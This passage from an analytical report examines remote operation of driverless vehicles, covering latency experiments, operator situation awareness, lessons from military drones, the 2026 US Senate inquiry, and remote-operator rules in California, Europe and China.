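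In an experiment by Lim and colleagues, people driving around virtual cones stayed on course at delays of up to 300 ms by taking more time, about 6.6 seconds instead of 5.4. At longer delays they sped up again, and at 900 ms they took about 5.4 seconds but strayed nearly four times as far from the middle as at 300 ms. (The preprint's overall table gives 3.36 seconds for 900 ms, but this must be a misprint, because the averages for its three groups of drivers are all above five.) Lim and colleagues think the drivers put arriving ahead of safety. The drivers may simply have given up trying to steer accurately, since steering badly has no consequences when the obstacles are virtual.

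Lim and colleagues also put the limit at 300 ms, but their statistics support a higher one. The error at 400 ms did not differ significantly from the error at any shorter delay, and 500 ms was the first delay that was clearly worse. However, they report that cone hits rose significantly after 300 ms. A company that wanted a margin of safety could reasonably choose 300 ms, as long as it didn't assume that performance drops sharply beyond that point.

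Years of ordinary driving helped only when the delay was short. Without delay, the four people with more than ten years' experience strayed about a third less than those with one to four years. At a delay of 900 ms, the two groups did almost equally badly. Four people are too few to settle the matter, but the result is a reason not to assume that experienced drivers will cope with a bad connection.

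Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested delay and picture quality together because a weak mobile signal tends to worsen both. The 25 participants (21 men, average age 27.5) each made five drives in a simulator with a fixed seat. The route included a construction site, a broken railway barrier, pedestrians getting off a bus and a box rolling into the road. For four of the drives, the researchers added 100 or 300 ms of delay and sent the video at 500 or 2,000 kilobits per second. The fifth drive had no added delay and a much better picture.

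Even in that best case, the total delay from steering input to screen was 413 ms, which is more than the 300 ms rule allows. The other drives had total delays of roughly 500 to 700 ms. The experiment therefore doesn't show what driving over a good connection would have been like.

With 300 ms of added delay, people reversed their steering more often than with 100 ms, which fits the cycle of correction and overcorrection. Crashes also seemed to increase. With the poorer picture, the estimates correspond to about 7 crashes in 25 drives at 100 ms and 16 in 25 at 300 ms. But crashes were so rare that the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a third to a more than sevenfold increase, so a finding of "no significant difference" is almost no evidence that the longer delay has no effect on crashes.

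The researchers consider 300 ms of added delay acceptable with the better picture, because average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best case. This is a strange test of safety, since an unchanged speed could equally mean that people failed to adapt to the delay. At 22 km/h, an extra 0.3 seconds of delay adds almost two metres to the distance a driver needs to stop.

They also argue that heart measurements reveal overload before driving suffers, and that a control room could use them to simplify an operator's screen in time. The idea is sensible, but their numbers do not support it. In their results table, a longer delay raises the heart rate and lengthens the interval between beats, which is contradictory because a faster heart rate means shorter intervals. The table also gives a higher heart rate for the better picture at the shorter delay, whereas they write that a poor picture raised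 it.

In a real car, the network may not be the largest source of delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compares the steering commands with the vehicle's response over about 250 seconds of driving. The lag was usually low but reached 750 ms. Much of it came from the vehicle's own steering system, which a faster mobile network would do little to speed up. The researchers considered their system safe only below 20 km/h. At that speed a car travels about four metres in 750 ms, and at 50 km/h it travels more than ten.

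### Joining a scene halfway through

Someone who answers a call from a vehicle first has to find out what has been happening, which a remote driver who has been steering for ten minutes already knows.

Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. The usual definition, from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant things in the surroundings, understanding what they mean for the task, and predicting what will happen next. A driver might see a ball roll into the road, understand that somebody was playing with it, and expect a child to follow.

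Clare Mutzenich and three colleagues applied the concept to remote operators in a 2021 article, which Royal Holloway's *New research outlines the role of the remote operator* (2021) summarises. One of their examples is a novelty trailer shaped like a dog. A vehicle's software might classify it as an animal and then be unable to account for its motorway speed. A person sees the same shape, understands that a car is towing it, and predicts that it will stay behind that car. The software fails at the second level, on which the third depends.

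An operator who joins late can also misunderstand a scene because some facts are no longer visible. After the Cruise crash in San Francisco, the injured pedestrian was under the vehicle. An operator who connected a few seconds later might have seen an undamaged street and an ordinary stopped car, and misunderstood the scene despite perceiving everything in the picture correctly. A replay of the last ten seconds before the stop would help more than a sharper picture, and the delay would do little harm if the vehicle was standing still in a safe place.

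The time an operator needs to understand a scene must depend on the question. An operator may recognise a shadow at a glance, but has to watch the cars move to judge whether a gap in traffic is closing. The delay experiments provide little evidence about this time, because their participants were already driving. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues deliberately placed their incidents close together, so that people went from one to the next and were not called in unprepared. Waymo's agents take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer, but this figure does not measure how well they understand the scene by then.

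A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in five seconds, so a remote operator called in at the moment of danger will usually understand the situation too late. This is a strong reason to have the vehicle stop before requesting help, wherever stopping is safe.

Showing a remote operator more of the scene does not necessarily help. In a doctoral thesis, Mutzenich (2022) developed a four-part measure of remote situation awareness, covering the surroundings, possible hazards, the driving actions under way and other road users. One of the experiments tested whether a rear-view picture, sound or both helped people understand a remote scene. People with the rear-view picture did worse. A likely reason is that they spent time on it that they needed for the road ahead. The participants watched recordings rather than controlling a vehicle, so somebody who has to reverse or change lanes might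 well benefit from the same picture.

### What the operator cannot feel or see

A driver in a car feels it brake and lean, and hears a siren before the ambulance appears. Using both eyes and moving the head slightly also help the driver judge close distances. A remote driver with ordinary monitors sees a flat picture and hears only the sounds the company chooses to transmit.

The simulator experiments cannot show how much the lack of motion and depth affects remote driving, because participants sat on fixed seats and looked at flat screens in every condition, including the one without added delay. Neumeier's drivers slowed down at 667 ms compared with other drives in the same simulator, so any loss from missing motion or depth was present in both. To measure that loss, researchers would have to get the same people to drive the same course twice, once in the car and once from a remote station.

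In an online survey on picture quality for Neumeier's thesis, 70 people rated video clips of real drives at five levels of compression and judged whether they would trust themselves to drive using them. At least one level was good enough for eight of the ten scenes. People rejected even the best version of the other two, a rainy night and a highway in the rain at dawn or dusk. The survey measured only confidence, since people rated short clips without driving. But confidence is relevant to whether an operator should accept a takeover, and the result suggests that remote driving may need a narrower ODD at night and in the rain than in daylight.

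Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on compression by Hoffmann and others, in which people reacted significantly more slowly at the two settings with the poorest picture. At a milder setting, people felt that the picture was hurting their driving, although their reaction times had not measurably changed. An operator who notices the problem this early can refuse the drive before it becomes dangerous.

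### Watching more vehicles

The experiments on delay gave every participant one vehicle, so they cannot show how well a person looks after several.

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* describes an experiment in which participants monitored automated vehicles and decided when to intervene. It included "call dilemmas", events of more than 20 seconds in which a vehicle requested help, stayed still after a light had turned green, was stuck at a junction, or stopped without giving a reason. The paper reports that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions. A person who intervenes unnecessarily may disrupt a vehicle that was about to resolve the problem itself, and neglects the other vehicles in the meantime.

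Each vehicle produced about one dilemma every ten minutes, and a dilemma lasted 51 seconds on average. A person watching one vehicle would therefore have a dilemma on the screen about 9 per cent of the time. With 12 vehicles, an average of one dilemma would be open at any moment, and with 30 vehicles, between two and three. The load formula for control rooms implies the same risk of overload, except that a Supervisor cannot leave moving vehicles in a queue.

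The researchers chose this rate to keep people engaged, but real work may be dull. According to Royal Holloway, Waymo's test vehicles handed over to a trained human once every 13,182 miles in 2019. If 30 such vehicles each averaged 15 mph, a person watching all of them would see one handover in about 29 hours, or roughly one every four shifts. Waymo's software has changed a lot since then, and a handover to a test driver is not the same as a request for help. But the calculation shows why a company cannot use an experiment with a dilemma every few minutes to predict how attentive its staff will be after a week without one.

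In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), Bogg, Birrell and colleagues at Coventry University review the research and criticise the assumption that a remote operator can easily replace a standby driver or safety officer in the vehicle. They mention business models in which one person supervises more than 30 vehicles. They argue that the remote job is different because delay, an unreliable connection and divided attention leave the operator with a poorer understanding of the scene, a heavier workload and less chance to step in on time. They conclude that engineers, who have asked "Can we teleoperate?", should instead ask "Under what conditions should we?" The answer, in their view, may be to restrict some remote roles or avoid them altogether.

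The experiments support judging remote driving task by task. Neumeier's participants parked about equally well with every delay but struggled between the pylons, so a general verdict would be wrong for one of the two courses. The number of vehicles per person also has to be judged by the person's role. Thirty is alarming for a Supervisor, but the criticism does not apply in the same way to Waymo's ratio of about 43 vehicles per agent, because those agents only answer questions.

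A company could fairly reply that Bogg and colleagues should also count the harm done when a vehicle with no remote help blocks a junction until a crew arrives. Avoiding that harm justifies a short, slow manoeuvre to clear the junction much better than it justifies replacing the person who watches a fast vehicle all day.

### Choosing a path instead of steering

If delay disrupts the cycle of steering and correcting, one remedy is to keep that cycle inside the vehicle. When a lorry blocks the lane, a remote driver has to steer round it and correct the car's course several times, waiting each time to see the effect. A remote assistant only has to approve a path shown on the screen, so half a second of delay makes the car set off half a second later. The vehicle's own controller then makes the corrections without relying on the mobile network.

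Shi and colleagues describe a mixed design in which the vehicle draws its proposed path over the camera picture and the remote driver follows it by hand, departing from it when necessary. This does not fix the delay, since the driver still does the steering.

The theory is convincing, but there is less evidence from human studies for it than for the harm done by delay. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) describes a related approach, in which a predicted path guides the vehicle. Nine people with an average age of 22 practised and then drove 11 tasks three times each. The researchers measured completion time, deviation from the course and steering effort. They counted a run as invalid if the vehicle left the road for five seconds, rolled over or averaged less than 18 km/h.

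Those rules remove the runs that matter most for safety. If one method of control makes people roll the vehicle more often, a comparison of the remaining runs might not show it. The speed rule also excludes cautious drivers who cope with delay by driving slowly, even though a company may want operators to do that.

Which method works better also depends on what has gone wrong. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues based their incidents on failures in detecting objects, planning a path and carrying out the plan. If the software has misidentified a shadow as an obstacle, or cannot find a way past a lorry, a person can correct it with a choice on the screen. If the vehicle cannot follow its own plan, offering it a better path will not help, and somebody may have to steer. A path can also contain an obstacle that the software has not detected. The stump in Houston, which was hidden in the grass, could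 have been in the way of an approved path as easily as a steered one.

When a vehicle has stopped but its sensors and controls still work, the remote operator should first try choosing a path for it to follow. That leaves direct steering for rarer, harder cases. An experiment that compares the two methods on the same easy course will not show how well either works in those cases.

### Lessons from military drones

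Professional military crews have flown aircraft remotely for decades. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, flew fighters for the US Navy and later studied drone operators at work. She thinks robotaxi companies are repeating the military's early mistakes. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) summarises her five lessons on delay, control design, workload, training and emergency planning.

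Cummings's example of delay involves remote assistance. A Waymo operator told a car to turn left when the video showed a yellow light, but the real light had already turned red. Cummings says that having Waymo's assistants closer than the Philippines would help, but the gain would be small. Manila is about 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco, and a signal in optical fibre covers that distance in roughly 0.06 seconds. The mobile network, the video processing and above all the person's thinking can each take longer. Even an assistant across the street who thought for two seconds could approve a turn on a light that had since changed. It would be better for the vehicle to check the light again before it acts on the answer.

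Drone operators' mistakes with controls are more directly relevant to remote driving. In one case, operators shut down a drone's engine when they meant to launch a missile. Missy Cummings reports that some companies operate driverless shuttle buses with ordinary video game controllers, and that confusion about which mode the controls were in contributed to a recent crash in Orlando. She also saw this type of accident in military aircraft. "You're not sure who's in control," she says in Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026). This mistake is more likely with Tesla's arrangement than with Waymo's, because a Tesla operator can switch between advising and driving, and has to know whether a command will advise the car or drive it.

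Cummings warns that watching many drones can overwhelm a person, and that the same person gets bored and less alert in quiet periods. Both risks apply to any Supervisor on the road, probably with less margin for error than in the air, where the nearest obstacle is usually much further away. For agents who answer requests, the main danger is a surge of requests like the one in San Francisco.

The military changed its training once it understood which skills the job required. Axios reports that no regulations set the qualifications of remote operators for self-driving cars. Waymo requires its agents in the Philippines to hold a driving licence there and retrains them every six months. It also checks all its agents' driving history, colour vision and spatial recognition. These requirements are reasonable, but a licence mostly shows that somebody can drive a car, and Waymo's agents do not drive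 the cars. An exam built from past requests, including misleading ones, would be closer to the work.

The last lesson, on handling lost contact, is the hardest to transfer from drones to cars. A drone that loses contact may land or fly itself to a safe area. It has empty sky around it and usually some time, but a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in mid-air. A car can stop, but the San Francisco blackout showed that the company has to plan where its whole fleet can stop without blocking the streets.

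### From the simulator to the road

The three experiments with the most detailed results on delay all took place in simulators, mostly with young volunteers. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues recruited mainly from a university, while Lim and colleagues used employees of their own institute and people who had answered a notice. Neumeier's participants only needed a driving licence. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues defend using young participants because future remote operators will probably be young and comfortable with technology. A bigger problem than age is that their participants had a short practice drive, whereas a working operator may have thousands of hours of practice and a manager who reviews their crashes.

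Working operators should handle a steady, moderate delay better than these volunteers because they have more practice. Practice may also make them complacent, which an experiment lasting an afternoon would not detect. People also behave differently in simulators because nobody can get hurt, so those who sped through the cones with a 900 ms delay might have stopped immediately on a real street.

Evidence from real vehicles is much patchier. The 5G steering measurements come from a real car, but they are more about the car than the driver. Shi and colleagues cite a field study by Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2025) in the Campus FreeCity project, which produced design recommendations for control-room screens. Cummings's lessons come from professional crews, but they operated drones. For working operators on public roads, the public record consists largely of incidents, such as Waymo's wrong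 answer in Austin and Tesla's five crashes, with no count of the times things went well.

Company records could add to the evidence from experiments. The studies by Lim, Neumeier and Trautmannsheimer included 700, 280 and 125 drives, for a total of 1,105. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week and already grades its agents' answers for correctness. If one ride in a hundred led to an answer, Waymo would collect about 4,000 graded decisions by working operators every week.

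## The US Senate inquiry of 2026 and the legal duties of remote operators

In February 2026 a US senator asked seven driverless-vehicle companies for some of the records that experiments cannot supply. Markey (2026) sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often remote staff step in, where they work, whether they hold driving licences, how long signals take to reach them and whether their advice had contributed to any crash or near miss.

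The location of the staff drew attention first. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of the company's agents work overseas, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Politicians in both parties were concerned. Markey is a Democrat, and within two weeks the Republican congressman Buddy Carter had asked the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, to investigate foreign-based remote staff (Carter, 2026).

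All seven companies replied, but none said how often its staff intervene. Nicole DuPuis of May Mobility wrote that the rate keeps changing as the software improves, and that companies count interventions differently, so the numbers could mislead. Nuro's James Owens raised concerns about security, privacy and trade secrets. Waymo's McNamara argued that competitors would learn how its engineering was progressing, and that the raw number of requests is "not material" to judging the ADS. Tesla skipped the question and mentioned trade secrets at the end of its letter. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies", and Zoox did not address the question.

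DuPuis makes the best of these arguments, but it supports adopting a common definition rather than keeping the figures secret. Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold the breakdown by city and time of day that Waymo uses to plan shifts than to withhold one national average.

### What an intervention rate would show

Cruise had once been more open. In November 2023, a month after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote online that its vehicles received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. The company also told CNBC that a vehicle needed help every four to five miles. These figures are consistent with roughly half a minute to a minute of help each time, since a vehicle travelling at an assumed city average of 12 mph takes about 22 minutes to cover four and a half miles.

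Waymo's published numbers do not rule out a rate of remote help requests as high as Cruise's. Its vehicles drive more than 4 million miles a week, so one request every four to five miles would mean 800,000 to a million requests a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock could spend 42 to 53 seconds on each. The real rate may be far lower, and McNamara says that it has fallen, but outsiders cannot tell from the number of agents.

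Markey's letter to Waymo cites a former remote operator who reportedly had to "disengage" the driving system around 30 times a day, although Waymo reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. Markey calls the discrepancy unexplained, but the two figures probably count different things. California's disengagement reports count the occasions when a test vehicle leaves autonomous mode. A vehicle stays in that mode when a remote operator answers its request for help, so these requests do not add to the count.

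Motional came closest to giving a number. Its policy director, Samuel Wempe, said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 per cent now. These percentages describe the mix of requests, not their number, so they don't show whether the cars need help less often. Suppose Motional's cars needed help 100 times per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them for obstacles. Wempe's figures would fit a fall to about 11 requests if those for other reasons stayed at 10, but they would also fit an unchanged total of 100 if those requests rose to 94.

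A request rate alone would also be ambiguous, because a vehicle that requests help less often may be failing to detect its problems. A more useful account would include the number of requests per mile, how many of the staff's answers change what a vehicle does, and how many of those answers are wrong. Markey asked for the first two. The question about crashes and near misses would have covered the worst cases of the third, but the companies' replies gave little detail. Aurora repeated that its staff do not drive. May Mobility pointed to NHTSA's crash data, and Zoox said that its crash reports would mention any part its staff had played. Only Motional said outright that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss, and its cars typically still carry a person who can intervene.

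### Latency, staff location and licences

The companies were more forthcoming about latency, here the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and control room. The table combines their letters with later messages to Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, as his office reports them.

| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case | Where staff work | Driving licence | Direct driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
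| Aurora | Not given | Not given | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | US | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the staff, 80 ms back | Not published | Las Vegas | US, except a few staff with a physical disability | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published | United States | US | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given | Austin and Palo Alto, California | US, held for at least three years | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph |
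| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms overseas (medians) | Not published | Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities | Philippine licence for staff there | No, apart from a 2 mph tool for clearing a traffic lane |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms | United States | Required | No |

Markey had asked how long a vehicle waits, on average and at worst, before a person starts work on its request, and how long the vehicle then takes to act on the answer. The figures in the table measure something different, since they leave out any time spent in a queue. Waymo came closest to answering by giving its average time from request to response, but no company gave a worst-case wait. In the San Francisco blackout, vehicles were left standing at junctions because they were waiting for an agent.

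The senator's staff concluded that the range of average delays, from 100 to at least 300 ms, "exposes serious risks" and that each company had in effect set its own safety threshold. The range shows only that the connections differ. If an agent takes five seconds to study a scene, a vehicle with a delay of 100 ms each way receives the answer after 5.2 seconds, and one with 300 ms each way after 5.6. An answer can go out of date in five seconds, but the extra 0.4 seconds adds little to that risk. The figures also mix medians, ranges and one-way values for separate directions, so small differences are hard to interpret.

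The staff cite the 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues, in which participants steered a simulated car, to show that a 300 ms delay is dangerous. In February, Markey had written that such a delay "can reduce driving performance". By the end of March, the claim was that it can make remote driving "dangerous". The staff then acknowledge that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance, which removes most of the support for their conclusion.

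Latency matters much more at Tesla, whose operators sometimes steer, so here the complaint about secrecy is fully justified.

The staff also argue that Waymo's figures contradict its claim that distance matters less than the route a signal takes through the network. Both sides are partly right. McNamara points out that Waymo's American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. But distance probably accounts for more than half of the extra 100 ms, since a signal takes about 60 ms to travel from San Francisco to Manila, and Waymo cannot remove that part with a better network. The delay is still small for somebody who answers questions.

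The staff's argument about knowledge of the road is stronger. A Philippine driving test is unlikely to cover the duty to stop for an American school bus, for example. Waymo trains its overseas agents in local road rules and certifies them for each type of request. This may well prepare them better than a general licence would, but nobody outside the company sets or marks the exams.

The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin worked in Michigan, though, so the incident is poor evidence against overseas staff. Markey's office cites it in the report and asks whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The second question is reasonable. The incident is much better evidence against the assurances all seven companies gave that the ADS would not follow dangerous advice, since Waymo's did. One case disproves an absolute assurance, although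 it cannot show how often the checks fail.

Several companies said that a vehicle pulls over if it loses contact. Such a vehicle relies on people to continue the trip, but if it can pull over without them, it does not rely on them to avoid a crash. The staff therefore make another mistake in the report when they treat the companies' statements as an admission that the vehicle relies on timely information from people. Their next objection is better. They point out that the companies assume a vehicle will always find a safe place to stop, which many vehicles in San Francisco and Wuhan did not.

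### Tired or intoxicated staff

Markey's letter states that no federal or state law explicitly requires remote operators to be sober at work. The companies' own checks vary. Waymo randomly tests 45 per cent of its agents every three months. If each draw is independent, an agent has about a 91 per cent chance of being tested at least once in a year. Tesla also tests at random. Aurora screens applicants and tests employees when a manager has reason for suspicion. At May Mobility, staff declare before each shift that they are sober and rested, and a manager then assesses them.

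Working hours vary just as widely. Interiano describes 12-hour day and night shifts at Aurora, with breaks away from the desk. May Mobility's shifts last 7 hours 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Waymo gives nine-hour shifts as examples, and its agents can log out whenever they are tired because the software passes their requests to somebody else. Logging out is easier in a shared pool than when one person watches one vehicle. None of the letters reports whether mistakes become more common late in a shift, although Waymo should be able to find out from its agents' grades.

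### Washington's response

Markey published the findings on 31 March and wrote to NHTSA asking it to investigate. The letter is more measured than the report. In it, Markey (2026) concedes that remote staff "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard. NHTSA's later dealings with Waymo over school buses and closed freeway lanes concerned what the vehicles did on the road.

NHTSA already has some power over remote staff. Zoox needed an exemption from federal vehicle rules for its robotaxi, and the company's general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko, told Markey that the exemption expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements for it. The Senate report concludes that companies work "without any federal standards", which is correct for the industry as a whole but overlooks this case. NHTSA could attach similar conditions to other exemptions, but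 not to ordinary cars with steering wheels, which don't need an exemption.

The most detailed proposal in Congress concerns lorries and buses. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a transport bill that a House committee approved by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. Despite the title, the full House had not yet voted. Under the bill, remote drivers would need the qualifications and licence for a commercial vehicle, and both they and the dispatchers of driverless vehicles would have to work in the United States. A committee of unions, companies, police and others would recommend how many vehicles one person may be responsible for.

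The bill would also count time spent monitoring a driverless commercial vehicle as driving time. American lorry drivers may drive at most 11 hours in a shift, so an Aurora employee who monitored lorries for a 12-hour shift, less an ordinary lunch break, would be at or near the limit. Aurora could argue that its staff only respond to requests rather than monitor vehicles. The definitions of monitoring, assistance and driving would determine how long somebody may work and which licence they need, so companies would have a financial reason to dispute them.

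Two other bills address the problem through its effects. Markey introduced one in January that would make companies report miles driven, unplanned stops and injuries, according to his office's *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Mandate AV Companies Report Traffic Safety Data* (2026). Unplanned stops per mile would show how often vehicles got stuck despite their remote staff, though not the number of requests. The second, from the California congressman Kevin Mullin, would set national standards to keep driverless vehicles out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Markey has also promised a bill on the location, latency and qualifications of remote staff.

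### California's law

California went further than Congress. On 30 September 2026 its governor signed a law on driverless vehicles that takes effect on 1 July 2028. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the law as setting new emergency response requirements.

Legislators changed the bill substantially. An early version called for at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles and required both assistants and drivers to hold a California licence. Another version, which the California State Assembly analysed, set the ratio at one to five. At one to three, a company with 3,000 vehicles on the road would need 1,000 people on duty, compared with the 70 agents Waymo had worldwide in February.

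GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the final text, including a summary by the legislature's lawyers that contains no fixed ratio. Under the summary, remote drivers must work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California, but neither rule applies to remote assistants. On that reading, Waymo can keep its agents in the Philippines. This seems inconsistent with the law's findings, which state that anybody "providing remote input" must be in the country because of latency. Florida was the only state that already required remote operators to be in the United States, according to Markey's letter.

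California requires a company to have enough staff for remote drivers or assistants to respond immediately to every call or incident that needs them, rather than to meet a set staffing ratio. The company must also secure enough network capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions it identifies in its planning. The law excuses a company when a wider telecommunications failure outside its control cuts off the vehicles. A fault in a company's own cloud platform, which caused the stoppage in Wuhan according to one commentary, would presumably not be excused.

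This rule is better than a ratio because it addresses the delay that blocks streets and lets a company with capable software employ fewer people. Zoox says it already reduces the number of available robotaxis when its staff are too busy, which would be one way to comply. Another is to make vehicles ask for help less often, but a regulator could not tell from response times whether only needless requests had been eliminated.

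The law also covers vehicles that remote staff cannot move. Companies must immediately send a local technician after a crash or a request from emergency services, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles will set guidelines for arrival times. If a whole fleet fails, the company must tell local authorities where its vehicles are. For commercial vehicles without a steering wheel and pedals, remote staff must be able to switch the vehicle off, move it as firefighters direct, or put it in neutral so that firefighters can push it. The replacement rules still require a person with an overview of the fleet to answer the emergency telephone line within 30 seconds.

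Every quarter, companies will have to report technicians' response times, stranded vehicles, obstructions, crashes and requests from emergency officials, and the department will publish summaries. The lawyers' summary of the rules does not list the number of times vehicles request help from remote staff, so Californians will probably not learn how often agents tell robotaxis to proceed.

Cities and counties can sue the company over a breach, which is not a crime, and the penalty for obstructing emergency responders for more than 30 minutes can reach $10,000, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

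### Rules in Europe and China

European countries started earlier, and most have separate rules for driving from a distance and for supporting a vehicle that drives itself. In the table, "keeper" means the person or company that runs the vehicle, usually its registered owner.

| Rule | Who may do the job | What they must do | Who is liable | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, technical supervisor | A person with a technical qualification, a driving licence and training | Approve manoeuvres, deactivate the ADS, react to fault warnings, contact passengers | The keeper, even without fault; the supervisor if negligent, with compulsory insurance | In force since 2021, with detailed rules from 2022 |
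| Germany, remote driving | A licensed and specially trained driver | Drive one vehicle in an approved area | The keeper, and the remote driver as its driver | Five-year trial from December 2025 |
| France, remote intervention | An authorised person | Start or stop the ADS, order or approve manoeuvres, change the route | The vehicle's insurer compensates victims; the manufacturer can be criminally liable for the ADS, and the operator for personal fault | In force since September 2022 |
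| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A "remote intervention operator", with no personal licence specified | Support the ADS, without driving | Mostly a matter for national law | In force since 2022 |
| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Staff of a licensed operating company | Detect and respond to problems during a journey | The insurer pays victims first; the regulator can penalise the company | Passed; the government planned full operation for late 2027 |
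| China, transport ministry guidelines | Remote safety officers, at least one for every three driverless taxis | Watch over the taxis and step in | National and local traffic law | Trial guidelines since 2023 |

Germany demands the most of the individual. Its 2022 ordinance required a technical supervisor to have an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate. This makes sense for the part of the job that Koopman would call a Maintainer's, because an engineer may understand what a braking fault means for the rest of the trip. But a degree seems unlikely to help somebody decide whether a dark patch is a shadow. The supervisor need not watch the vehicle continuously, and may approve a manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge it and it does not appear to endanger anybody. This limit on approvals is valuable because it gives an employee a legal reason to refuse when the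 picture is poor.

Someone hurt by a German driverless vehicle does not have to find out whether the supervisor or the software made the mistake. The keeper pays either way, through an insurer, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under the separate ordinance on remote driving, the remote operator counts as the vehicle's driver and has a driver's duties. A company such as Vay therefore works under rules close to those for an ordinary car, while a robotaxi company works under rules for a vehicle with no driver.

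In France the manufacturer can be criminally liable for a death or injury that occurs while the ADS is driving, if the system was at fault. French law treats the remote operator's own mistakes separately. A court applying this law to a case like Austin, where the agent supplied a wrong fact and the ADS planned and carried out the manoeuvre, would have to decide how much of the manoeuvre to attribute to the agent.

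The EU regulation is about approving vehicles, so it leaves the training of remote staff largely to the member states. Its most important provision for remote operators bars a remote intervention operator from driving and requires the ADS to continue performing the dynamic driving task. Approval under this regulation therefore does not cover direct control of the kind Tesla uses. A new EU directive on product liability, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets injured people claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence. It will probably help a person hurt by faulty software more than one hurt by an employee's mistake.

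Britain licenses the company that supports vehicles with nobody in charge on board. Under its Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. This affects the role of Supervisor, because a company that relied on staff watching video, ready to press a stop button, could not claim that the vehicle was driving itself.

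Remote driving falls outside that scheme. In February 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended a separate licence for companies that drive vehicles from beyond the line of sight. Its proposals, which are not law, would ban remote driving from overseas because British police and courts could hardly enforce the law against somebody abroad. Remote drivers would be responsible for bad driving, but not for a failed connection or other faults beyond their control. Victims would receive compensation without having to prove who was at fault.

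China's guidelines contain the fixed ratio that California dropped. They allow remote safety officers to replace the person on board a driverless taxi only in areas approved by the city government. Other rules determine liability. In Shenzhen, for example, the owner or manager of a vehicle without a driver pays first and can then claim from the manufacturer of a defective product. The main duty in the draft national safety standard falls on the vehicle, whose ADS must be able to cope when remote help fails.

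### Licensing people or holding companies responsible

These laws differ most over whether the state should approve each worker or hold the company responsible for the whole remote operation system, from camera to brakes.

Unlike company policy, a personal licence can stop a worker from taking the same job at another firm, because an authority can withdraw it. It can also protect the worker. Markey compares remote operators to aircraft dispatchers, who need a federal certificate and agree the flight plan with the captain. A dispatcher who considers a flight unsafe has the legal standing to object. A remote agent whose employer measures handling time might want the same standing so that they can take a full minute to look at a school bus.

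But the agent controls very little of what determines the answer. The company writes the prompt, chooses the cameras, sets the length of the queue and decides how many colleagues are on duty. In Austin the prompt combined two questions, and suspending the agent's licence would not have fixed that. An ordinary driving licence also tests the wrong skill for somebody who never steers. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected to the early bill on similar grounds, because the bill imposed the same requirements on remote drivers and remote assistants. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, also called the California licence an arbitrary geographical restriction.

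Holding the company responsible for the whole system puts pressure on the party that can change it. Dave Cortese, the state senator who wrote the California law, argued in his office's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* that companies should not leave first responders "to figure out the consequences". The weakness of this approach is that the company also holds the evidence. Seven companies have just declined to tell a US senator how often their staff intervene, and a city attorney may not find it much easier to learn whether a slow agent, a bad prompt or a software fault caused a blocked street.

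The penalty also has to be large enough to change a company's behavior. Staffing one more desk around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year, which costs about $175,000 at an assumed $20 an hour. A company would have to avoid more than 17 of California's maximum $10,000 fines every year to cover that cost. Losing a permit is a far stronger threat, as Waymo found in November when the state closed its freeways to the company's vehicles. Regulators can make that threat without proving which employee or line of code was at fault.

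For remote driving it makes sense to combine personal licences with company responsibility, as the Law Commission proposed. The driver can brake or refuse to go, and a personal licence can cover those decisions, while the company should answer for the connection and the equipment. For remote assistance the case for company responsibility is much stronger. Workers would still need to pass exams on the questions they actually answer, such as recognising a school bus's signals in a poor picture. Waymo already has exams of this kind. A regulator could approve them, check a random sample of real answers each month and publish the error rate, which would be a better public guide to safety than which country issued a worker's driving licence.

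## Delivery pods and pavement robots: what their remote operators do

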